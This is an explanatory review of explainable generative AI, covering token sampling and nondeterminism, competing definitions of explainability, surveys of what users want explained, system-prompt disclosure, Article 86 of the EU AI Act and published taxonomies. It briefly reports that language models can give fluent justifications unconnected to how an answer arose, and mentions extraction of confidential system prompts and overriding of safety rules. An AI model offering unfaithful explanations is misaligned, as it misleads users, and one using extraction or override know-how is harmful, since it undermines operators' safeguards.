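# Explainable Generative AI: Taxonomies, Methods and the Research Agenda

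## What is a generative model, and what does it mean to explain one?

Explainable generative AI is the study of how to make systems that produce text, images, code and other content understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their output. It is a branch of explainable AI (XAI), which developed mostly around systems that classify or score inputs, such as a program that accepts or rejects loan applications. A generative model instead produces new content by sampling from a learned probability distribution. Schneider (2024) gave the branch one of its names in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review from the University of Jyväskylä that screened 261 articles and included 63, found scattered approaches and no standard way to evaluate them.

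Large generative models are hard to explain partly because what they learn is spread across billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a specific output, which is why people call these models black boxes.

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a chatbot that she has had heartburn on most days for three weeks and asks whether she should worry. The chatbot replies that the cause is usually harmless, but recommends that she see a doctor because the heartburn has lasted this long. It cites a web page from a public health service. She wonders why the chatbot gave this answer.

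### How the output comes about

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of its steps:

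P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose that the reply about heartburn has got as far as "You should", and count each word as one token. The model gives "see" a probability of 0.6, "try" 0.3 and "wait" 0.1. With made-up numbers for the two tokens after that, four of the possible continuations come out like this:

| Continuation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Product |
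|---|---|---|---|---|
| see a doctor | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.432 |
| try an antacid | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.189 |
| see a pharmacist | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.108 |
| wait a week | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.030 |

If a hundred people sent the same prompt to the same model and every response got as far as "You should", about 43 responses would continue with "see a doctor", 19 with "try an antacid", 11 with "see a pharmacist" and 3 with "wait a week". The rest would continue with something else.

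Operators can narrow the spread with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so everyone should get "see a doctor".

In practice, even setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical outputs. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of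 addition can slightly change the sum, and the order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When the engineers fixed the order, all thousand texts matched, but generation was slower. Part of the true cause of a sentence can therefore be how busy a server was, though few people who ask for an explanation have that kind of cause in mind.

The probabilities come from training, which Schneider divides into up to three phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words across large amounts of text. Instruction tuning then uses example tasks with the desired outputs, and alignment tuning uses human judgments, such as rankings of rival answers, to make the model more helpful and less harmful. A chatbot also has software around the model. For the heartburn question, that software may run a web search and paste the results into the prompt, with an instruction to answer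 from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it is one way a cited page can get into an answer.

Many image generators use a different procedure, called diffusion. In training, software adds random noise to real images in small steps until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, settling coarse structure before fine detail, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. Without a user's request, this produces an arbitrary realistic image. A user's request adds a correction at every step. *Generative Models* (2026) describes an early version in which a separate classifier estimates how well a noisy image z fits a label y. Each step follows the direction ∇ ln p(z) + w · ∇ ln p(y | z), where the first term points towards images that look real, the second points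 towards images that fit the label, and w sets the weight given to the label. Later work extended the idea from labels to text prompts. The same prompt produces different images from different starting noise.

### Explainability, interpretability, transparency

Explainability is the extent to which people can get understandable reasons for what a system does or produces. Interpretability is how easily a person can understand a model's internal workings directly. Transparency is how openly a system's makers and operators disclose facts about it, such as its data, design, limits and rules. A very transparent system can still be barely interpretable. For example, a company could publish everything about the heartburn chatbot, including every parameter, and still nobody might be able to say why it recommended a doctor.

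The Jyväskylä review draws roughly these distinctions, but many other authors do not. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, explainability concerns "how" a system made a decision and interpretability concerns "why", including what the decision means to the user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) nearly reverses these meanings, using interpretability for how language models operate in general and explainability for why a model produced a specific output. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a widely used survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, treats the two words as equivalent.

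Researchers also disagree on how interpretability and explainability depend on each other. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) identifies three positions. Some authors hold that a model with transparent workings explains its outputs by default. Others hold that an explainable model is always interpretable, but an interpretable model may not yield a valid explanation. A third group uses the words interchangeably. Practitioners are similarly divided. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language systems, and 7 accepted the terms as interchangeable. Usage varied more among the academics than among the people in industry.

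The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "explainability" to cover interpretability as well. Their *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. The audience matters because an account that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a patient.

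This confusion matters in practice. A hospital whose contract requires an "interpretable" chatbot could be asking for reasons behind individual answers, as NIST uses the word, or for a model whose internals a person can follow, as machine-learning papers use it. It is safer to state what must be explained, as some official texts do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* quotes Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives affected people a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken", and a Chinese framework that lists internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces and output results.

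### Kinds of explanation, and kinds of access

Four more pairs of terms come up constantly.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | A separate method produces the explanation after training has finished | A tool deletes words from the woman's message one at a time and records how the reply changes |
| Built-in (also intrinsic or ante hoc) | The model's design or training makes the explanation available as it works | The chatbot's design forces it to pick a passage first and write each sentence from that passage |
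| Local | It covers one output | "Three weeks" tipped this reply towards a doctor |
| Global | It covers the model's behaviour in general | The chatbot recommends a doctor for any symptom that has lasted over a fortnight |
| Faithful | It reflects what caused the output | The reply credits "three weeks", and without those words the advice changes |
| Plausible | It convinces its reader, true or not | The reply credits "three weeks", but the advice would have been the same after one day |
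| Black-box access | An investigator sees only inputs and outputs | A journalist sends the chatbot 500 versions of the question |
| White-box access | An investigator also sees the parameters and internal activity | An engineer records which parts of the network respond to "heartburn" |

The word-deleting tool represents a family of feature-attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known. Such a tool is post-hoc, usually local, and can work with black-box access, so terms from different pairs can be combined freely. A good explanation is both faithful and plausible, but a reader can judge plausibility on sight, while checking faithfulness takes an experiment. The people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted an explanation that is easy to understand and that, as one of them put it, "actually reflects what the model does".

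Investigators differ in how much of a model they can access. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, class prompts, outputs and token probabilities as outside the model, and its parameters, layers and architecture as inside. Makers of open-weight models release the parameters, makers of closed models keep them private, and some companies disclose a part. Access to what lies outside the model also varies. An investigator whom the company allows to see token probabilities can read the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 directly, while one who sees only text has to estimate them by asking the same question hundreds of times and counting how often each answer appears.

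### Reasons and causes

When the woman asks "Why did it say that?", she may want the reasons that justify the advice, such as the fact that heartburn lasting for weeks sometimes has a cause that needs treatment, and a doctor can find out. Or she may want to know what in her message, the retrieved page and the model's training made the words "see a doctor" likely. Miller separates the two, since a justification tells people why a decision is good and need not describe how it was made. Legal scholars draw a similar distinction. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), explaining a decision means picking out the main factors that led to it, and justifying it means also showing why it is right and just, so an explanation is part of a justification. With a chatbot, however, the reasons that justify the advice may have played no part in producing it.

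Suppose that the people who ranked answers during alignment tuning always preferred the ones that mentioned a doctor, and that the model now recommends seeing one whenever a message contains a symptom. The medical reasons for the woman's advice would still be sound, but they played no part in producing it, and the same chatbot would recommend a doctor for a paper cut. Conversely, an engineer might correctly establish that the words "three weeks" raised the probability of "see" from 0.4 to 0.6, but this causal finding would be useless to someone deciding whether to book an appointment.

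An experiment can separate the cause of the advice from its justification. We can change "for three weeks" to "since this morning" in her question and ask it again, enough times to average out the randomness of sampling. If the advice stays the same, the length of her illness did not cause it, even if the reply gives that as the reason. Neither result would refute the justification, because it is a claim about heartburn rather than about the chatbot.

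For decades, AI developers have moved between explaining what caused a system's decision and justifying the decision. Early expert systems, which reasoned with hand-written rules, produced explanations by putting those rules into words. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) recounts that this proved inadequate, that developers turned to arguments for why a decision was right, and that researchers credited these arguments with better adoption. The same review warns that justification can become persuasion. Language models make this easier because they can produce a fluent justification for almost any output. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, describes an "illusion of explainability" in which the justification comes from the same generative process as the answer and may have little causal connection with how the answer arose.

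In philosophy, *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of reasons: normative reasons, which count in favour of an action; motivating reasons, for which someone acts; and explanatory reasons, which explain why the action happened. It asks whether explanations of AI should follow the pattern of motivating or explanatory reasons in humans. It also argues that a justification needs content, something said and something that supports it, and that examining internal computation does not reveal content in people or in machines. If that is right, white-box access alone will not turn a causal explanation into a justification.

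Miller borrows a related point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who splits "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". The first is about causes, such as the physics that makes planets round, and the second is about purposes, such as making ball bearings round so that they roll. The chatbot's advice to the woman certainly has a cause. It may also have a purpose, if the company trained the chatbot to be cautious in order to avoid harm or lawsuits. Whether the model has purposes of its own is a much harder question, but most explanations of outputs don't require an answer to it.

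Sampling limits how far a causal explanation of an output can go. Miller reports that people usually ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid, and that a sensible contrast needs two cases with largely the same history, so that the difference stands out. Suppose a model tells one woman to "see a doctor" and her neighbour to "see a pharmacist". The history is the same up to the last token, where the odds are four to one. The prompt and the model explain those odds, but only the random draw explains why she and her neighbour read different words.

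For reasons like these, *Explainable Generative AI* concludes that an explanation should account for the range of outputs a model might produce, rather than explain what caused a single one. That seems too strong, because the woman has one reply to act on, and she can still learn what made it likely and how likely it was.

### What a user could be asking

About that one reply, a user could ask any of the following:

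- Why should I see a doctor rather than wait another week? This asks for a justification, and medical evidence answers it.
- Why a doctor rather than the emergency department? The advice is the same, but the contrast is new and so is the answer.
- Which words in my message led to this advice?
- Did the advice come from the page it cites, or from training data, with the link added afterwards?
- Does the page support the advice? Anyone can check this by reading it, with no access to the model at all.
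- Would I get the same reply if I asked again? Repeated runs would tell.
- Would a man of seventy get the same reply?
- Does it send everyone to a doctor? This calls for a global explanation.
- Why does it sound so cautious? This concerns one property of the reply, its tone, and leaves the recommendation aside.
- What happened inside the model between my question and its answer? Only someone with white-box access can begin to find out.
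- What rules did the company give it for health questions? This is a matter of transparency, and the company has to disclose them.

The woman can open the link in the reply to check whether the page supports the advice. The link doesn't show whether the page had anything to do with the advice she got, though it may seem to answer several of these questions at once.

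## What do people who use generative AI want explained?

Software engineers use the term "explanation need" for something that a user does not know about a system and wants to learn. Such needs also arise with ordinary software. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider, 2026) counted 3,298 of them in 4,495 app reviews. A typical example would be a customer asking why an update removed the offline mode. There is less evidence about generative AI. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, found that reviews of explainability for language models still pay too little attention to what different audiences need.

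### What programmers asked

Sun, Agarwal and colleagues studied this question before ChatGPT existed, in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022). They held nine online workshops with 43 people from one large technology company, mostly software engineers, researchers and data scientists. Each workshop covered one of three uses: translating code between programming languages, completing code a programmer has begun, or turning a plain-English request into code. Participants read about Alex, a fictional engineer whose team has just got such a tool, and looked at code a real model had produced for his task. Then they wrote down everything Alex would want to know.

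The researchers sorted the questions into 11 categories, listed here from most to least frequent. An asterisk marks the four that were not prominent in earlier research on systems that classify or score.

| Category | Example (paraphrased) |
|---|---|
| Input* | How specific must a request be to get good code? |
| Output | Will the code handle errors correctly? |
| How it works in general | How exactly does it generate code? |
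| Performance | How correct will the translation be? |
| How to | How can I get it to write more efficient code? |
| Control* | Can I choose which packages it uses? |
| Why, or why not | Why didn't my input work? |
| Data | Where did the training code come from? |
| System requirements and impact* | Can I use it in a closed-source project? |
| Limitations* | Which situations does it not cover? |
| What if | What happens if the input is invalid? |

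About 16% of the questions concerned input. A programmer can phrase a request in many ways, and the phrasing changes the code that comes back, whereas a loan applicant only has to fill in a fixed form.

Many explanation methods try to answer the question "Why did it produce this?", but it came only seventh in the workshops. The set-up may have lowered its rank, because participants were imagining a tool that most of them had not yet used, and Sun and colleagues observed that "why" questions usually followed a surprising or suspicious output. Someone who had worked with the tool for a month would have had more surprises to ask about, and perhaps fewer questions about what to type. Even so, the workshops suggest that explaining individual outputs would not answer most of users' questions.

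In the second half of each workshop, the researchers showed mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. One was a fact sheet about the model, and participants most often wanted it to include examples and tutorials. Another drew a wavy line under lines of code where the model's uncertainty was high. Participants thought this would help them find weak code, but also wanted to see the alternatives and learn why the uncertainty was high. A third highlighted the parts of the input that the model had weighted most heavily. "It's what trains me as the user to use the AI better," one participant said. The last showed that Alex's colleagues were using the tool too, and participants wanted to know what errors those colleagues had run into and how they had tested the code. Most requests had a practical purpose, such as rewriting a prompt or deciding which line to check.

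### What users say they lack

For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. All three groups put accuracy and privacy first when asked what matters most in using these tools. Builders were more likely than end-users to care about understanding how the tool works.

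The survey covered 13 features. Users could come across six of them while using a tool:

- a label saying that AI produced the text
- an explanation in plain language
- a confidence indicator
- a statement of what the tool should and should not be used for
- sources
- the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model.

The other seven concern governance: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmark results, privacy information, and a way to challenge a harmful or mistaken answer.

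Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5 and said whether a tool they used provided it. The researchers converted importance to a scale of 0 to 100, took the percentage of "yes" among the "yes" and "no" answers as availability, and subtracted:

gap = importance − perceived availability

For example, 66% of end-users said that their tool provided privacy information. The importance of this information to them was about 91, so the gap was 25 points.

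| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Mean importance of the 13 features | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Mean perceived availability | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Mean gap, in points | 35–36 | 17–19 | 22–23 |
| Gap for confidence indicators, in points | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

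The mean gaps are ranges because Smith and colleagues give slightly different figures in their text and in a chart.

The three groups hardly differ on importance, so almost all of the difference in the gaps comes from what people think they are getting. Smith and colleagues see this as a sign of power, because builders have the most influence over which kinds of transparency exist and the results suit them. The figures for system cards, documents in which a company describes a system's design, test results and known risks, fit that view. System cards are among the industry's main forms of disclosure, yet fewer than a third of end-users know of them. End-users who knew of them rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

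However, the survey measured only perceived availability. An end-user and a builder could use the same chatbot and give different answers because only the builder knows where to find the privacy settings. Builders may also have access that consumers lack, for instance to token probabilities. Of the 400 respondents, 121 didn't know whether independent audits were available and 112 didn't know whether information about training data was. The calculation leaves these people out, so the gaps for governance features are less certain than the gaps for features that users can see on the screen.

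A rating scale also lets people rate everything as important, and no feature averaged below 3.97 out of 5 in any group. The scenarios are more informative because each respondent had to pick the three most useful features. In a low-stakes scenario, where a user asks a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, the top three choices in every group were sources, an explanation and a confidence indicator. End-users then considered a health scenario, in which someone has had a headache for four hours and asks what could be causing it. The share of end-users who chose a statement of usage limits rose from 12% to 44%, ahead of the 39% who chose a confidence indicator.

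That rise probably overstates how much the stakes matter, because the statement of the chatbot's limits was more useful for the headache than for the north pole. The north pole statement was that people should use the chatbot only for "educational study support", which is little help with a question about the pole. The headache statement was that people should use it for general information, not diagnosis, and consult a medical professional. Some respondents may have chosen the headache statement because it was good advice about headaches.

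The explanation in the north pole scenario has a different weakness. The chatbot attributes its answer to "reviewing multiple sources and selecting the one with the strongest scientific consensus", and 74% of respondents across all groups put this explanation among their three choices. A language model can write that sentence whether or not it describes what happened, and respondents had no way to tell whether it was faithful, so the result is evidence of demand for a plausible explanation. The same applies to the confidence indicator, a sentence in which the chatbot states that it is 96% confident.

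The task mattered as well as the stakes. When builders had to decide which of several models to put into a product, the share who chose at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. End-users rarely chose governance features when they were looking at a single answer, but they cared about governance too. In a focus group of 20, they asked where their data goes, who stores it, and who would hold the company responsible. Even a faithful explanation of one output would not answer those questions.

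The sample limits how far the percentages generalise. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and 110 through their own professional networks, including most of the policymakers. About two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, a similar share were under 35, and only 12 came from the poorer group of countries. More importantly, Smith and colleagues asked people what they wanted but did not have them try out a confidence indicator or a list of sources, so the results don't show whether either would improve anyone's judgement.

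### How people check answers now

Accuracy comes first for most users. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey on how people already check for it, using a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Of those surveyed, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers work at Google and at the research institute of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service campaigns.

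Respondents answered an open question about whether they check the results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, and 24% rarely or never. Only 25% mentioned comparing the answer with another source, such as a search engine, the pages that the tool cited or a human expert. The true rates may be lower, since saying that they check makes people look sensible. About 11% said that they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people with this habit will miss errors that look normal.

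People who don't check the tool's output often said that their tasks were unimportant, or that checking would waste the time they had hoped to save. Others trusted the tool because it had served them well. One respondent trusted it "because it has access to the entire internet", which would be a poor reason even if it were true, because the internet contains false information.

Respondents also marked the phrases they liked and disliked in sample notices about AI errors. General warnings that AI makes mistakes were unpopular, perhaps because most people already knew that. Instructions to double-check were more popular, though many people wanted to know how to do it. Respondents also asked how often the system is wrong, which subjects it handles most reliably and where it gets its information. These questions are about the system in general, and the answers would have been useful to the woman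 with heartburn before she typed anything.

Respondents also liked statements that AI is constantly improving, and Kelley and colleagues advise developers to include them. This advice is less convincing because the exercise measured which phrases people found pleasant or helpful, and a reassuring phrase could easily make a reader check the output less.

### Whether to publish the system prompt

Companies could disclose the system prompt immediately, because it is ordinary text. It may set a chatbot's tone, the tools it can use and the subjects it must avoid, and it takes precedence over what the user writes. If the health chatbot recommends seeing a doctor for any symptom that has lasted more than two weeks, the reason could be one line in its system prompt. Operators can also change these instructions quickly. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist and hateful output, and xAI blamed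 unauthorised changes to the system prompt.

A few companies, including xAI and Anthropic, publish at least some of their system prompts. Most keep them confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, asked 109 users about this. 89% wanted some transparency, with 68% saying definitely and 21% saying it depended on the situation. Several people in the second group wanted to see the prompt when a chatbot gives medical, legal or financial advice, or when it refuses a harmless request. The most popular form of disclosure was the full text (27%), followed by a summary (23%).

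Companies have reasons to keep these prompts secret. Someone who knows the instructions may find it easier to write text that overrides them or to get around the safety rules, and competitors could copy them. Security risks seemed a valid concern to 73% of users, misuse to 57%, and the use of published prompts as a political weapon to 40%, but most users still wanted disclosure. When asked about their own use, over half saw no reason to keep the prompt from them. The rest worried mainly that it would be too much information or impractical.

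Keeping system prompts secret may also protect companies less than they hope. Neumann and colleagues assembled 1,309 system prompts, mostly from public online collections, some of which consist of prompts that people had extracted from closed systems.

Users may not feel strongly about the system prompt, despite the 89%. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, system prompts had one of the largest gaps in every group, but when respondents could pick only three features, 17% chose the system prompt in the north pole scenario and 9% of end-users chose it in the health scenario. People readily say yes to more information when they don't have to give anything up for it. Publishing the prompt would also leave some questions open. The woman could read that the chatbot has an instruction to be cautious, but someone would have to remove the instruction and ask her question again to find out whether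 it caused her reply.

Many users want to do more than read the instructions, and 79% of the 109 wanted some influence over the system prompt. They differed on how. Of all 109, 20% wanted to set preferences, 15% to choose from ready-made options and 14% to have the prompt adapt automatically, while only 8% wanted to edit it freely. The programmers in the 2022 workshops had also asked for control, so this wish is not limited to people who write code.

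### What the law entitles people to

Some laws that legislators present as transparency laws mainly require companies to disclose that AI is involved. Smith and colleagues cite Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 942 as examples. In their survey, knowing that AI was involved was a priority for a third of policymakers, but for only 13–15% of end-users and builders.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* comes closer to what people ask for. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, in fields such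 as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, with some legal exceptions.

If an employer used a language model to rank job applications and turned the woman down because of her rank, she could ask the employer what part the ranking played and what decided the outcome. The wording of paragraph 1 does not oblige the employer to trace the ranking to particular words in her application or to examine the inside of the model. She has no such right for her heartburn question, because no organisation made a decision about her. The article also does not cover private use, because the Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

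It is less clear when the right begins. *Article 86*, an online copy of the provision that predates the latest changes, gives 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were behind schedule. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, says that the general date of 2 August 2026 still stands and that the amendment postpones only certain obligations and types of system. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says that the rules for high-risk systems in the annex are among those postponed, to 2 December 2027.

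Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that determines which systems count as high-risk is one of those postponed. A company could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

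## How do the published taxonomies classify explanations of generative models?

The company behind the heartburn chatbot could explain its answer in at least five ways. It could highlight the words in the woman's message that mattered most, link to a source, show the reasoning the model wrote before answering, name a concept that was active inside the network, or attach a confidence score. Researchers have published several taxonomies that sort explanations like these. One of the most detailed is by Schneider, who in 2024 found no earlier review of explainability for generative AI as a whole.

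### Schneider's dimensions

Schneider classifies explanations by output scope, meaning whether they cover one property of the output or all of them. An explanation of a reply might account only for its cautious tone, or it might try to cover its tone, length, order and advice together. He draws this distinction because a generated image can contain millions of bits, and a user can ask about any feature of it, whereas a program that accepts or rejects loan applications produces only one bit. He considers it nearly impossible for a user to grasp the reasons for every detail of a complex output, so in practice somebody has to choose which properties to explain.

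Interaction scope is whether an explanation covers one input and output or a whole exchange. Suppose a user sends a chatbot ten messages, gets annoyed and closes the chat without booking an appointment. An explanation of the whole exchange would cover how the user's messages and the replies shaped each other, and why the user gave up. Schneider found no technique designed for this. His nearest example is a study of people negotiating prices with a language model, in which the researchers analysed the conversations by hand to explain the outcomes.

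Explanations also differ in modality (text, pictures, numbers or a mixture) and in whether the user can ask for more. Schneider describes an interactive system in which a language model translates a user's plain-language question about another model into one of a fixed set of operations, such as listing the most important inputs or changing one of them.

A related dimension is whether the content of an explanation is static or dynamic. A heatmap is static because it gives every word or pixel a relevance score, whatever the output. A written explanation can be dynamic because its content can change with the output. For a picture of a red car, it might mention the effect on the viewer, and for a snowy landscape, it might point to the word "bright" in the prompt. This selectiveness makes written explanations easier to read, but they can also omit an important cause without the reader noticing.

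Schneider then asks what developers can change to get an explanation, and calls this the foundational source. There are four:

- The model. Designers can replace parts of a network with parts that are easier to understand. SoLU, a formula for computing the output of artificial neurons, made some neurons easier to interpret but hid other features.
- Optimisation, meaning the goal that training pursues. The developers of InfoGAN, an image generator, added a training goal that made it represent handwriting style separately from the shape of a digit.
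- Training data. A model that never meets the word "because" in training will never use it to give a reason.
- The prompt. A user can tell the model to reason step by step, or to answer only from supplied documents.

This dimension is less clear when Schneider applies it to existing techniques. He lists heatmaps under "model" because they draw on a finished model, although making one doesn't require redesigning the model. The label therefore covers both methods that change the network and methods that leave it as it is, so a company can't tell from the label alone whether it has to train a new model.

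Schneider's definition of white-box access includes access to the training data and training procedure, and "grey-box" covers everything between that and seeing only outputs. Most of the techniques he classifies need white-box access. People outside the companies that make closed models can still ask the models for self-explanations, or delete words from a prompt and see how the output changes, but deleting words produces a coarser heatmap than using token probabilities.

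The taxonomy also separates self-explanations from those that another model or algorithm produces. The last dimension is how difficult the example is to explain. In one study that Schneider cites, explanations written by GPT-3, an early large language model, got worse much faster than human ones as the examples got harder. Difficulty is an odd dimension for a taxonomy of methods, since it is a property of the example being explained. It is still useful to include, because a method that has been tested only on easy examples may do worse on hard ones.

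### What a good explanation should do

Schneider also lists desiderata, the properties that explanations should have. Some come from older research on explainability and others have become important with generative AI. These are the main ones:

| Property | Older or newer | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Older | Reflect how the model reached its output | An exact account of a large model would take too long to follow |
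| Plausibility | Older | Be understandable and convincing | Text is easy to follow even when it is false |
| Completeness | Older | Include every relevant factor | The number of factors grows with the model and its output |
| Verifiability | Newer | Help people check the output | Checking takes effort |
| Lineage | Newer | Trace the output to data, processes and the people responsible | Several companies may have contributed to one system |
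| Cost | Newer | Be worth the expense and the value given away | Competitors can train their own models on the explanations |
| Security | Newer | Give attackers no help | Details of how a system decides can be exploited |
| Uncertainty | Newer | Convey how sure the system is | Models write fluently even when they are wrong |

He adds that explanations should be interactive, suit the individual user, and be as helpful, honest and harmless as the model's outputs. They should also change when the model's behaviour changes and otherwise stay much the same.

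These properties can conflict. In the negotiation study, people asked the language model for its decision criteria, then used the answers to get better deals. More faithful answers would have been more useful to them. Explanations can also give away commercial value. The developers of the Alpaca model trained it on text extracted from one of OpenAI's models, which saved them the expense of collecting data from people. Step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable for such training.

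Schneider does not rank the desiderata and declines to say how much companies should disclose. This leaves a large gap, because a company could cite security or cost to justify withholding the information a user needs to verify an answer.

### The Jyväskylä review

While Schneider worked out what a taxonomy should contain, *Explainable Generative AI*, by Kumarage and Saarela of the University of Jyväskylä, surveyed what researchers had published. They searched six databases in April 2025 and kept 18 reviews and 45 empirical studies. They excluded preprints, although they acknowledge that new methods often appear there first.

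The search terms narrowed the sample further. A paper had to contain both a phrase such as "explainable AI" and a phrase such as "generative AI" in its title, abstract or keywords. The search could therefore miss a paper about the "interpretability" of "large language models". This may be why the list of techniques omits circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a network work together on a task.

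Some of the studies in the review don't explain generated content. One uses LIME to show which words led a language model to classify a message as harassment. Another highlights the regions of an image that a detector used to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, so it explains the detector rather than the generator. The review is therefore better evidence of what researchers call explainable generative AI than of which methods exist.

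Kumarage and Saarela sort the techniques into pre-existing, modified and novel. LIME and SHAP are pre-existing. The modified techniques, which were the most common, adapt or combine older ones, for example by applying SHAP to a simpler stand-in for an image generator. The few novel techniques include Concept Lens, which shows the effects of editing images through a generator's internal representation, and self-explanations by language models.

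Novelty is a poor way to group explanations. The four mock-ups from the 2022 programming workshops fall into all three categories. The fact sheet is pre-existing, the uncertainty markings and highlighted input are modified, and the display of colleagues' experiences is novel. Chain of thought appears as both pre-existing and modified. Written justifications count as pre-existing in one study, while self-explanations count as novel in another. The labels reflect how researchers described their work at the time, and any novel technique that succeeds will soon count as pre-existing.

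The review's other main contribution is its "GenAI Explainability Triangle", which has three corners:

- Generative mechanism transparency is the extent to which a system reveals how it produces outputs, including its internal representations, its random sampling and any documents it retrieves.
- User-centred interpretability is how understandable and useful an explanation is to a particular person.
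- Evaluation fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects the system's real behaviour, which researchers should be able to check by repeatable tests. It is close to what other authors call faithfulness.

Improving one corner of the triangle can weaken another. A complete record of token probabilities would reveal a lot about how the model produced the heartburn reply, but the woman could do little with it. A friendly paragraph would suit her better, though she couldn't tell whether it was accurate.

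The review matches each corner of the triangle to an audience, with mechanism transparency for developers, interpretability for end-users and fidelity for regulators. This is too simple, because the woman needs fidelity at least as much as a regulator does. An inaccurate explanation could lead her to put off seeing a doctor. Kumarage and Saarela present the triangle as a conceptual framework and have not tested how its corners interact in real systems.

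### Explanation as one part of transparency

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) is less centered on the technology and treats explanation as one of four approaches to transparency. The other three are publishing evaluation results, communicating uncertainty, and model reporting, which includes documents that describe a model's training data and intended uses. Model reporting mainly helps people understand what a system can do, while explanations are meant to show how it works.

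Sometimes another approach is more useful than an explanation. If the company published a test in which doctors agreed with 95% of the chatbot's advice about digestive problems, the result might help the woman more than a heatmap when she decides whether to follow the advice, even though it would not explain why she got her particular reply.

Liao and Vaughan separate uncertainty from explanation, whereas Schneider includes uncertainty among the things an explanation should convey. Separating them is useful in practice because a confidence score doesn't give a reason for the output. The score can also measure the probability of one wording rather than of the advice it expresses. For example, if a model gives "see a doctor" a probability of 0.4, "visit your GP" 0.3 and "ask a doctor to check it" 0.2, the most likely wording has a probability of only 0.4, but the same advice has a total probability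 of 0.9, and neither number is the probability that the advice is correct.

They also classify explanations by which part of a system each one covers. The reply the woman received may depend on the original model, on later training for health questions, and on the search software that chose a web page. An explanation of the model alone would not show that the software chose a bad page. Schneider describes such systems too, but his taxonomy has no dimension for the component being explained.

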